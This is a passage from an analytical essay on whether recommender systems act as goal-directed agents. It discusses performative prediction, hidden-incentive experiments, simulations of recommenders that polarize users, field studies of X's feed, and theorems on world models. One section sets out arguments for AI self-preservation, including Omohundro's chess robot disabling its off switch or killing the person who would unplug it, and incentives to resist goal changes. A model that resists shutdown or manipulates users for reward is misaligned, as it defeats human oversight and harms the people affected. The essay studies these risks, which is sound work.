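The predictor that ignores history follows the chain exactly. If people who had seen B clicked on it at 30% instead of 20%, B would overtake A once s passed 1/11 instead of 1/6. If they clicked at 9%, B would never overtake A. Therefore, which item a new user sees depends on how strongly B changes people, even though the model only predicts the next click.

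By the adaptation test in *Discovering Agents*, this means the recommender can be said to influence people in a goal-directed way. The dependence is real, but this reading seems to overstate what the recommender can do. The same system fails to show B when the benefit of showing B would go to C, and it keeps showing clickbait that loses clicks. It adapts to its influence on people only through changes in each item's average click rate in the logs.

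The dependence also shrinks as the model gets more information about each user. For the history-tracking predictor, the strength of B's effect determines what people who have seen B will get, but doesn't affect what new users get. Large platforms such as X feed long histories into their models, so they are probably closer to this case. But histories are never complete. A platform may not know what somebody watched on another site, and a model may treat two people alike when only one of them has changed. Some of the dependence returns to the extent that the model pools such people.

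*Discovering Agents* suggests that Everitt and colleagues had a different kind of model in mind, one that predicts what the original user would click. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), which shares two authors with the original diagram, describes this model in more detail. Designers learn a model of someone's preferences, freeze it, and use it to score recommendations, so that later changes in the person can't affect the score.

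Everitt and colleagues warn that such a model's click predictions must not include the effect of opinion changes caused by earlier posts. They propose estimating how many clicks each post would get if it were the only one the platform offered. Carey and colleagues mention two options: a model that assumes posts are independent of each other, or one trained by showing a single post to each user. Assuming independence would not be enough on ordinary logs, because the history-ignoring predictor also assumes it and its estimate for B still includes the effect of the change. Showing each user one post does work, because s is then zero and the estimate for B stays at 0.08, but a platform training this way would have to discard most of its data.

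Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the effect of removing the incentive with the example of a robot trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A long path earns 1 point, because the ice cream has melted by the time the robot arrives. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot can clear the way by pushing him into a river. An ordinary planner pushes him in. A robot trained as if the person will always stay where he is takes the long path, because under that assumption pushing him gains nothing. If he falls in by accident, though, the robot takes the short path.

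The history-tracking predictor behaves like this second robot. It won't give up a click to make a new user fond of B, but it will show B to anyone who has become fond of it. Nobody had to design this limit, which results from counting one click at a time. Farquhar and colleagues stress that removing a system's incentive to change something makes the system safe only if its ordinary behaviour, without that incentive, does little harm to that thing. They call this property stability, and people's tastes may lack it. In their simulation, users' preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random.

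### Learning and steering

Researchers who study predictions that affect what they predict have a more general way to describe retraining. They call the effect performativity. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, point out that a model which influences people can reach a low error in two ways. It can learn, which means fitting the people it finds, or it can steer, which means moving people to where they are easier to predict. If φ is the current model, θ its replacement and D(φ) the data that people produce under φ, the replacement's error once it is in use splits into two parts:

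Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ]

The first term on the right measures learning, and the bracket measures steering.

Ordinary retraining picks the θ that minimizes the first term and ignores the bracket. It changes the data, but it doesn't choose the model for that effect. In the two-item example, retraining even moves people in the direction that raises the loss. When two-visit users see only A, a correct model has an average log loss of 0.325. When they see only B, the history-ignoring model has a loss of about 0.405, because clicks on B are more frequent and more mixed. A model that steered its users to reduce its loss would therefore keep them on A, but retraining keeps them on B once B has taken over.

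A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would give the same model back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers, because the resulting data give no reason to change the model, even though a different model might do better on the data it would produce. With two-visit users, showing everyone A and showing everyone B are both stable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the idea to settings such as music platforms, where the effects of past recommendations accumulate. It shows that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches a stable sequence of models, meaning that no single fixed model would have predicted the resulting data better. This comparison holds the data fixed, so showing everyone A can meet the guarantee even though showing B would have brought more clicks.

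Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more reassuring result. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video. The true watch time depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the prediction itself, because the platform promotes videos with high predictions. If quality contributes q minutes and each predicted minute adds β minutes of real watching, repeated retraining gives

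new prediction = q + β × old prediction

For a video with q = 2 and β = 0.5, the predictions go 2, 3, 3.5 and so on, and they approach 4 from any starting point. The feedback doubles the watch time, but a video with half the quality would end up at 2, so the ranking still follows quality. If β is 1 or more, the predictions grow without limit, but Hardt proves that a suitable penalty on large predictions restores the result.

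The ranking is sure to stay the same only if promotion helps all videos equally. Hardt also works out the case where β varies between videos. There, a video with q = 1.5 and β = 0.7 ends up at 5 minutes, above the better video's 4. Retraining then favours whatever gains most from being promoted, much as it favours B once enough people have seen it twice. His predictions end up in the same place wherever they start because, in his basic model, a small change in a prediction has only a small effect on watching. The two-item example differs because the recommender shows only the item with the higher estimate, so a tiny change in an estimate can switch every user from A to B.

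Anyone who compares whole recommenders can see the extra clicks that come from changing users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden when a myopic learner can't respond to it and revealed when an outer loop can. Suppose a company runs an A/B test between the history-tracking predictor and the drifted one that ignores history. If the test counts one visit per new user, the history-tracking predictor wins by 0.10 clicks to 0.08. If it counts two, the drifted predictor wins by 0.28 to 0.20, and the company keeps the version that changes its users.

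## Experiments and field studies of influence on users

Researchers can test whether an outer loop keeps the versions that change users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike built two tiny problems and a simulated news site. In each, a learner could improve its results by changing its own future inputs, and they recorded which learners did so.

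"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" calls an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is "revealed" to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and "hidden" if it would not. A learner "pursues" the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

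Suppose a company scores a news recommender on how accurately it predicts clicks. The score would rise if unpredictable readers left the site, so this scoring creates an incentive to drive them away. A learner that never sees who comes back the next day cannot respond to this incentive, but an outer loop that compares several recommenders after a month can. Even with such a loop, the recommenders may not end up pursuing the incentive, either because learning which articles drive people away is too hard or because other ways to gain accuracy are easier.

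If a learner ignores an incentive, that is therefore only weak evidence that the incentive is hidden from it. So Krueger and his colleagues started with problems simple enough that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive it could respond to. They call these problems unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of code.

### A bad forecast that pays off later

In the supervised test, the learner has no inputs and predicts two random numbers at each step. Both numbers average 0, so the best forecast for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is exactly 0 at the next step.

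Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. A learner that keeps predicting just over 0.5 for one number has an error of about 1.25 on that number and none on the other. Its forecast for the first number is worse, but its total error is more than a third lower.

Plain gradient descent passed this test. It adjusts each forecast to reduce the error on the current number, which pushes both forecasts towards zero. A click predictor is trained the same way.

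Krueger and his colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners, each in its own copy of the problem. After a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, including everything they have learned, and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to predict above 0.5 will soon have a low error, so the outer loop tends to copy it. With large populations, learners often failed the test, even though each one's training was still pushing its forecasts towards zero.

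### A prisoner's dilemma with one's past self

The test for reinforcement learning is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

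Defecting always adds half a point to the current round's reward but takes one point from the next round's. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperation is worthwhile for any learner with a discount factor above 0.5. The learners in the test had a discount factor of zero, so they should have defected. Cooperating counts as failing the test because it means giving up reward now to improve one's later situation.

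A simple myopic learner passed the test, but learners trained with population-based training often failed, especially when the population was large and the outer loop copied learners frequently. A large population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners, and frequent copying gives them more chances to spread.

Learners failed even when the outer loop ran after every round and used only that round's reward, so a longer time horizon can't explain the failure. Krueger and his colleagues suggest that the outer loop was exploiting a correlation between a learner's current and past actions. A steady cooperator earns 0 per round, while a learner that switches to defecting earns 0.5 once and −0.5 in every later round. When learners are compared on a single round, most defectors will be past their one good round, so the cooperators will look better.

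To separate the two explanations, they tested each in its own experiment. The first replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adds up reward across rounds. Learners cooperated only when the loop counted more than one round, so a longer horizon is enough by itself to produce cooperation.

To test the correlation alone, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning with a discount factor of zero. This learner keeps an average of the reward after each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. If it had cooperated in half of all previous rounds, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so it would defect. But both averages depend on what the learner was already doing. A learner that has been cooperating mostly gets 0 for cooperating again, and one that has been defecting mostly gets −0.5 for defecting again.

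In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues display, the learner cooperated 80–90% of the time. Overall, ten of thirty runs failed. Some learners were still cooperating after 50,000 steps, but only when they started as if they had just cooperated, with a made-up memory of defecting twice and losing half a point. Without a starting point like this, every learner ended up defecting.

These runs show that setting the discount factor to zero does not guarantee myopic behaviour, though producing the failure took some deliberate setup. The mechanism is the same one that led a click predictor to favour item B in the two-item example. The learner credits an action with good results that came partly from taking the same action earlier. It does not compare a future in which it cooperates with one in which it defects.

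### Context swapping

Krueger and his colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, in which each learner spends one step in a copy of the environment and then moves to the next copy. If a learner gives up reward to improve later conditions in a copy, another learner gets the benefit, so the sacrifice does not make the outer loop more likely to select the learner that made it.

This worked well in both unit tests. It reduced cooperation almost to the level of learners without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten learners and copying after every round. It also stopped every Q-learning run from settling on cooperation.

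A platform could do something similar by moving its users between competing versions of a recommender each day. In an ordinary A/B test, a version that changes people gets credit for their later clicks. Daily swapping would spread that credit across all the versions. It would also hide benefits the company wants to measure, such as a better feed bringing people back.

### The simulated news site

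The news simulation has ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, one reader visits. A small neural network predicts which type of article the reader will click on, and the site puts an article in the top position by drawing at random from those predictions. The reader then clicks on something according to their interests. Showing an article has two effects:

- The reader's interest in that type of article always rises a little, at the expense of their other interests.
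- Readers of that type become more likely to visit again, and the increase is larger if they were already interested in the article.

Krueger and his colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each. They repeated every trial with population-based training, which replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. With this training, accuracy rose faster, the readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster, and interests changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, a site typically had only one type of reader left.

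This simulation tests whether an outer loop makes the changes in readers larger. It provides no evidence that news recommenders change real people, because the researchers wrote the rule that an article raises a reader's interest in its topic. That rule would apply even if the site chose articles at random.

Answering that requires comparing learners of equal accuracy, since a more accurate recommender might change readers more just by showing them what they like. At low accuracy, the outer loop was associated with smaller changes in readers than ordinary training was, and it was associated with larger changes only above 60% accuracy. Krueger and his colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

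The correlation from the prisoner's dilemma may also affect this result. A learner whose site has already lost most types of reader can predict clicks more easily, so it scores well and the outer loop copies it. This would spread recommenders that happen to have predictable readers, whether or not they would produce such readers elsewhere. The result also depends on the settings, and holds if the mix of readers starts out roughly even and changes faster than their interests do.

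Context swapping failed on the news site. It slowed learning when there was no outer loop and made no clear difference to how much readers changed when there was one. Krueger and his colleagues think the method doesn't suit this problem, because the 20 sites become different over time and a recommender that works on one may not work on the next. Real groups of users also differ, which seriously limits context swapping as a remedy.

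The outer loop in these experiments is also more powerful than a typical company's, because it overwrites the learned weights every few steps in populations of up to 1,000. Engineers who compare a handful of versions over two weeks select much more slowly, which the unit tests suggest makes failure less likely. Automated systems that run 100 experiments a week are closer to the conditions under which the learners failed.

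### Simulations of recommenders that plan

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, object that these learners are unlike the reinforcement learners that platforms such as Facebook have begun to use. In their own simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. Each post from the opposing side makes the user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research which found that exposure to opposing views can polarize people, but they stress that it is greatly simplified.

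A Q-learning recommender that took future clicks into account learned a strategy with three phases. For about the first quarter of the posts, it identified the user's political leaning. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrists what they already liked, since its recommendations couldn't change them.

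For the strong left user, showing eight right-wing posts in place of left-wing ones loses about 2.4 clicks. If those posts raised the user's click rate on left-wing posts from 40% to the 75% limit, the last 15 posts would bring in about 5.3 extra clicks. Giving up clicks early to gain more later is the sacrifice that the argument in *Human Compatible* requires. Drift can't explain it, because the right-wing posts would change the user, but the extra clicks would go to left-wing posts.

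Kasirzadeh and Evans also define a recommender as exploiting its influence if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations couldn't change preferences. This definition provides a formal test of whether training would select the same model anyway. The test distinguishes an aim from a side effect, but it can't distinguish planning from drift, because the click predictor that ignores history would also have learned something different if item B had no effect on anyone, even though it predicts only the next click.

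Each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the recommender, it converged on a strategy that polarized its users. But a crude rule collected a similar number of clicks by showing random posts for the first third of the session and then only posts from whichever source had done best.

Carroll and colleagues (2022) compared a planner with a myopic recommender in a simulation. They trained both with the same algorithm and varied how far ahead each one looked. Simulated users chose less randomly when their tastes were in certain regions, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving their tastes there. The planner averaged an engagement score of 7.49 and the myopic recommender 5.71. When the researchers scored the same choices by users' initial tastes, the planner got −0.08 and the myopic recommender 1.99. The planner had pushed nearly everyone towards one set of tastes, and its users liked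 what it showed them only because their tastes had changed.

The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but much less. It gave no weight to later engagement, so this influence was a side effect. An observer who saw only the direction of the change could mistake the recommender for a weak planner.

Both simulations show what a planner would do if changing users increased its reward, but not how often changing real people would increase it. Carroll and his colleagues say that they chose the setting so that a reinforcement learner would act on the incentive to change users, and that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, left out these caveats when it announced that the study, which used only simulated users, "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate" their users.

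### Field studies on X

Real feeds can change people, but a feed can do this without learning anything. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) analyses a platform that shows a user the same item forever. Each time the user clicks, their new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their current opinion and the item's position. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a user who starts at −1 and keeps clicking on an item at +1 ends up at about −0.14. That is more than two fifths of the way to the item's position, even though the platform never responded to the user. So to be evidence of goal-directedness, a field study that finds a change in users must also show why the feed displayed what it did.

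*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model identified political posts that expressed several kinds of hostility, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. These made up about a tenth of an average feed. After three days without changes, the extension moved such posts down for one group and added more of them for another for a week, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

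The researchers asked participants how warmly they felt towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare the size of each change to about three years of the long-run rise in hostility between American parties. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the warming and 0.2 to 4.8 for the cooling. The researchers measured feelings the day after the experiment, so the changes may not have lasted.

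This experiment can't show that X's recommender has an aim, because the researchers chose which posts to move. It does test whether posts change users' feelings and whether those changes increase engagement, two steps by which a recommender could gain from changing its users. Posts did affect feelings, but the experiment found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, so it provides no evidence that colder feelings lead to more engagement. The rate of likes was 5.5% in the group that saw more hostile posts and 4.5% in its control group, a difference that could be due to chance. A study of this size would miss the tiny gains that platforms care about, so it leaves open whether a recommender would benefit from making people more hostile.

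In an exploratory analysis from the same study, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This suggests a simpler reason why feeds contain so much hostility. A system that ranks posts by predicted engagement would promote political posts in general, including hostile ones, even if it gained nothing from changing how people feel.

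For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

Among those people, switching to the algorithm moved a combined measure of political attitudes in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For instance, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't. Switching also raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on the political attitudes of people who had already been using it.

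Part of the explanation seems to be that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Nearly 12% of those who switched to it followed at least one conservative account by the end, versus 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. As a result, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. X uses the list of followed accounts to choose posts, so this is auto-induced distributional shift on a real platform.

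The study can't show whether the algorithm's influence on users was an aim or a side effect, because the experiment could only turn the whole algorithm on or off. The algorithm showed conservative posts more often than the chronological feed did, but it might have done so because they were popular, because of the owner's preferences, or because of their later effect on users. Popularity alone could explain the difference, since posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. The results also fit poorly with the claim that feeds push people towards the extremes, because people's views moved in one direction without any increase in polarization.

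Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied which posts the algorithm promotes, not how it affects users. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), 715 users filled in a survey that measures 19 values, such as humility and hedonism. The researchers compared the posts in each user's "For You" feed with those from accounts the user had chosen to follow. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them.

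Replies appear to be the cause. People mostly liked and reposted posts they agreed with, but they often replied to posts that clashed with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but they had an outsized influence on what the algorithm showed next. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. In Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, the researchers attribute this difference to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to.

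This study was observational and didn't measure whether anyone changed, so it can't show that the recommender influenced users, let alone that it aimed to. A later change to the recommender is more informative. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, wrote in a post on X quoted by 404 Media that the company knew angry replies were filling people's feeds with provocative posts. In July 2026, the company multiplied the weight on predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends. According to Bier, this cut provocative material by a factor of about ten.

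If he is right, most of the provocation came from one term in the decision rule and went away when engineers changed that term. A system that provoked people to keep them engaged would have had an incentive to do it another way. X has published no data on the change, and a month is a short time for substitutes to appear. But on the evidence so far, the objective was badly chosen, and there is no sign that the recommender provoked people to increase their later engagement.

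### An experiment that could detect an aim

None of the three field studies compares what a recommender learns when influencing users helps it meet its objective with what it learns when influencing them doesn't help. Researchers can't easily remove a platform's influence on its users, but a company could run a unit test on a live feed by adding a harmless way to influence users and checking whether its recommender learns to use it.

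Suppose the company randomly divides some of its users into two groups and gives each group its own recommender, trained only on that group's clicks. In the first group, whenever someone watches a gardening video, cookery videos load faster for that person the next day, which leads to more clicks on them. In the second group, just as many people get faster cookery videos, but the company chooses those people at random. Gardening videos are equally appealing in both groups. The only difference is that, in the first group, showing a gardening video leads to more clicks on cookery videos the next day.

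If the first recommender ends up showing more gardening videos than the second, the reason must be those videos' effect on later clicks. An ordinary click predictor should show the same number in both groups, however often engineers retrain it, because the extra clicks go to cookery videos. A reinforcement learner with a horizon longer than a day should learn to show more gardening videos in the first group.

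The company could then add an outer loop to each group by testing many versions of the click predictor and keeping those that get the most clicks over a week. If versions that show more gardening videos start to get the most clicks in the first group only, the outer loop is responding to an effect that no single click predictor can use.

The experiment would need the same amount of exploration in both groups, because otherwise a difference in gardening videos might only reflect a search for information. The model would also have to distinguish gardening from cooking, so that clicks on one didn't raise its estimates for the other. A null result would mean little unless a long-horizon learner had found the planted effect with the same number of users and the same amount of time.

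## Planning, world models and generality

A recommender that learned to show gardening videos today to get more clicks on cookery videos tomorrow would have a goal in a limited sense. Most arguments about dangerous AI concern a system that also works against people who try to correct it or switch it off. Those arguments start from the system having goals, but they also depend on what it can represent, what it can do, and how much weight it gives to the future.

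### From playing chess to resisting shutdown

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) begins *The Basic AI Drives* with a chess-playing robot. He argues that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for other people's safety. In his view, it would do these things without being programmed to, because they follow from the nature of goal-driven systems. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduces the argument to one step: a robot that is off can't play chess, so a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on.

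*AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) calls a system intelligent if it is trying to accomplish a goal by acting in the world. This definition is about as broad as Russell's definition of an agent, and it can make it seem that having a goal automatically leads to resisting shutdown.

Suppose a chess robot wins six games a day and acts to maximize its expected wins over ten days, counting today. There is a 50% chance that somebody will switch it off permanently tonight. It can play all day, or it can spend half the day disabling its off switch and win only three games today.

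- Play all day: 6 + 0.5 × 54 = 33 wins
- Disable the switch: 3 + 54 = 57 wins

This robot disables the switch, but small changes to it reverse the result. If its model of the world contains only chess positions, it can't represent being off, so it expects 60 wins if it plays all day and 57 if it gives up half a day, and it plays. If it can only move chess pieces, it may foresee the shutdown but can't prevent it. If it counts only today's wins, it prefers the six from playing to the three it would get if it disabled the switch. And if it thinks the chance of shutdown is below 1 in 18, it expects to lose more wins by disabling the switch than it would save.

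*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a piece on Omohundro's website, takes the inference further. If the robot believes the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, because its utility function counts only chess and gives no negative weight to murder. Here the conclusion depends explicitly on what the robot believes about a particular person.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general form of the argument the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims would help achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His case for self-preservation starts from an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future". He also argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its goals, because it will do more to achieve its present goals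 if it keeps them. When X raised its weight on predicted replies, an agent that pursued the old mixture of replies and likes would have had a reason to prevent the change, but X's ranking model doesn't represent the weights or the engineers who set them.

Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests a psychological urge. People fill out their tax returns because not doing so would cause trouble that gets in the way of other things they want, not because they have a drive to do it. He adds that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognize such reasons, so he concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence.

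A narrow goal would not make such an agent safe. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on an island. A superintelligent agent that wanted clicks would therefore be as worrying as one with a grander goal, so the triviality of clicks does not set click recommenders apart from the agents in these arguments.

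Researchers disagree about how strong instrumental convergence is. Using decision theory, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if an agent's desires are random, instrumental rationality biases it towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its desires. This bias is weaker than a near-universal drive, and it too is a property of agents that choose by comparing outcomes.

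### Two lists of requirements

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in his 2020 essay *AGI Safety from First Principles*, breaks the relevant kind of agency into six features:

- **Self-awareness:** the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- **Planning:** it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism:** it chooses among these plans by the value of their outcomes.
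- **Scale:** its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- **Coherence:** its parts work together to carry out the plan it judges best.
- **Flexibility:** it changes its plans as circumstances change.

A click recommender applies the same rule every time, but it has no plan for its parts to carry out, so it does not do well on coherence. It is slightly consequentialist, since it compares posts by one predicted outcome.

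Joseph Carlsmith's report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), concerns systems with a shorter list of three properties. "Advanced capability" means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. "Agentic planning" means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. "Strategic awareness" means that those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

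Carlsmith emphasizes planning because people use the word "trying" loosely. They might say that a microwave is trying to warm their food, but not that it is planning to. MuZero, which learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, passes his test, but thermostats and forest fires do not. He leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, passes, because it carries out long and flexible strategies but may not represent their long-term consequences. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request fails unless it writes the plan to achieve some objective of its own.

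A strategically aware system should be able to answer questions about as well as a human could, such as what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. It should also use that knowledge in its plans. AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game of Go.

Advanced capability is the requirement that a large recommender comes closest to meeting. X's algorithm measurably shifted some users' political attitudes, and no human editor could pick posts for hundreds of millions of people. But Carlsmith uses the term for systems that could more or less fully automate a task such as persuasion, and a recommender can only choose among posts that others have written.

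Carlsmith focuses on these properties because he worries about systems that would work to undo people's efforts to stop them. Nuclear contamination, by contrast, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

### The world-model theorem

Both planning and strategic awareness require a world model, a representation that lets a system predict the consequences of actions. It is often hard to tell from the outside whether a trained system has one. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, whatever its design.

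The environment has a finite number of states. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, P, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a chain of instructions, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher in the next step". The number of steps in the chain is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer a choice between chains. The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action.

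The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth n or less, it has to satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy succeeds)

where δ is its failure rate. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem makes no assumptions about how the agent learned or whether it reasons.

The proof extracts the model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens on 30% of pushes, and an investigator wants to learn this figure from the robot's choices alone. She tells it to do one of two things:

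- press a red button, and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes
- press a blue button, and then have the door open more than k times in ten pushes

The robot's first move commits it to one of the options. A perfect robot presses blue when k is 2, because the door has a 62% chance of opening more than twice, and red when k is 3, because the door has a 65% chance of opening at most three times. Since the robot switches from blue to red when k reaches three out of ten tries, the investigator estimates that the door has a 30% chance of opening on each try.

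Ten pushes give only a rough estimate, because a perfect robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 26% and 35%. A worse robot gives a vaguer answer. With δ at 0.5, the robot may choose the less likely option as long as it is at least half as likely as the other, so it could switch anywhere from two to four. Richens and his colleagues prove that the estimate, P̂, always satisfies

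|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal of ten pushes has depth 21, and a goal of a hundred has depth 201. For a perfect robot at this door, the error in its figure is at most about 14 percentage points with ten pushes and under 5 with a hundred. The same bound of under 5 points applies to a robot that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, if it can do this for goals of a thousand pushes.

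The researchers also tried a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked well on average. These agents were designed to plan with a learned model, so the experiment tested whether the procedure can recover a model that is known to exist, and only the proof covers agents that weren't designed to have one.

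In this theorem, an agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that an outsider could reconstruct the environment from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

A second theorem in the paper covers myopic agents, which are optimal for goals they must achieve immediately after their next action. It proves that no procedure can use such an agent's choices to put any bound on the transition probabilities. To act optimally, the agent only needs to know which action makes the desired result most likely. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whether the door opened on 1% of pushes or on 99%. The agent's choices cannot rule out such an environment, so they give no information about the probabilities.

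Richens and his colleagues conclude that myopic agents don't need a world model. Such agents might have one anyway, since a system can have detailed knowledge that never shows in its choices.

### Less general agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents whose choices involve randomness, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because, at one half, an agent could satisfy the condition by tossing a coin to pick a button, and its choices would reveal nothing.

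Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. With ten pushes, the original either-or goals cover all 1,024 possible sequences of results, but his use only two sequences at a time, such as "the door opens once" and "the door stays shut s times in a row". If the door has a 30% chance of opening on each push, a perfect robot prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one opening (30%), but prefers one opening to four failures in a row (24%). These two choices show that the door's chance of opening is between about 28% and 32%.

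The theorem also holds when the agent can't fully observe its surroundings, even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes admits that this is counterintuitive. The theorem still holds because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can satisfy them by moving at random, so it needs knowledge only for its first choice. The agent can even achieve a goal without knowing it has done so. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the true probabilities.

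That caveat applies to recommenders, which observe users' clicks but not their tastes directly. A recommender that could achieve any goal about clicks would need a good model of clicks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would also model the tastes behind them.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) doubt that real agents meet the original condition. They prove that any imperfect policy that always takes the same action in the same state for a given goal will violate it for some sufficiently long goal, for any δ below 1. They therefore test one transition at a time. A robot that does well on goals that depend only on the door must have the door's probability roughly right, even if it is wrong about everything else. For the 30% door, with n at 20 and δ at 0.05, their bound on the error is just under four percentage points. The procedure takes the true probability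 as an input, so it can check what an agent knows but can't discover facts the investigator doesn't already know. On this view, an agent can model some transitions accurately and others poorly, so one can ask which transitions a recommender models accurately.

### What one can extract from a click predictor

These procedures don't work on an ordinary click recommender, because nobody can give it a new goal. It always uses the same rule to turn a user's history into a ranking. Someone who sees only the feed can tell which posts had higher click estimates, but not what those estimates were.

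An investigator with access to the predictor can read its probabilities directly. In the earlier two-item example, the predictor that tracks history gives item B a click probability of 8% for new users and 20% for users who have seen it. The 20% figure describes what happens to clicks after a recommendation, so this predictor contains a small piece of a world model.

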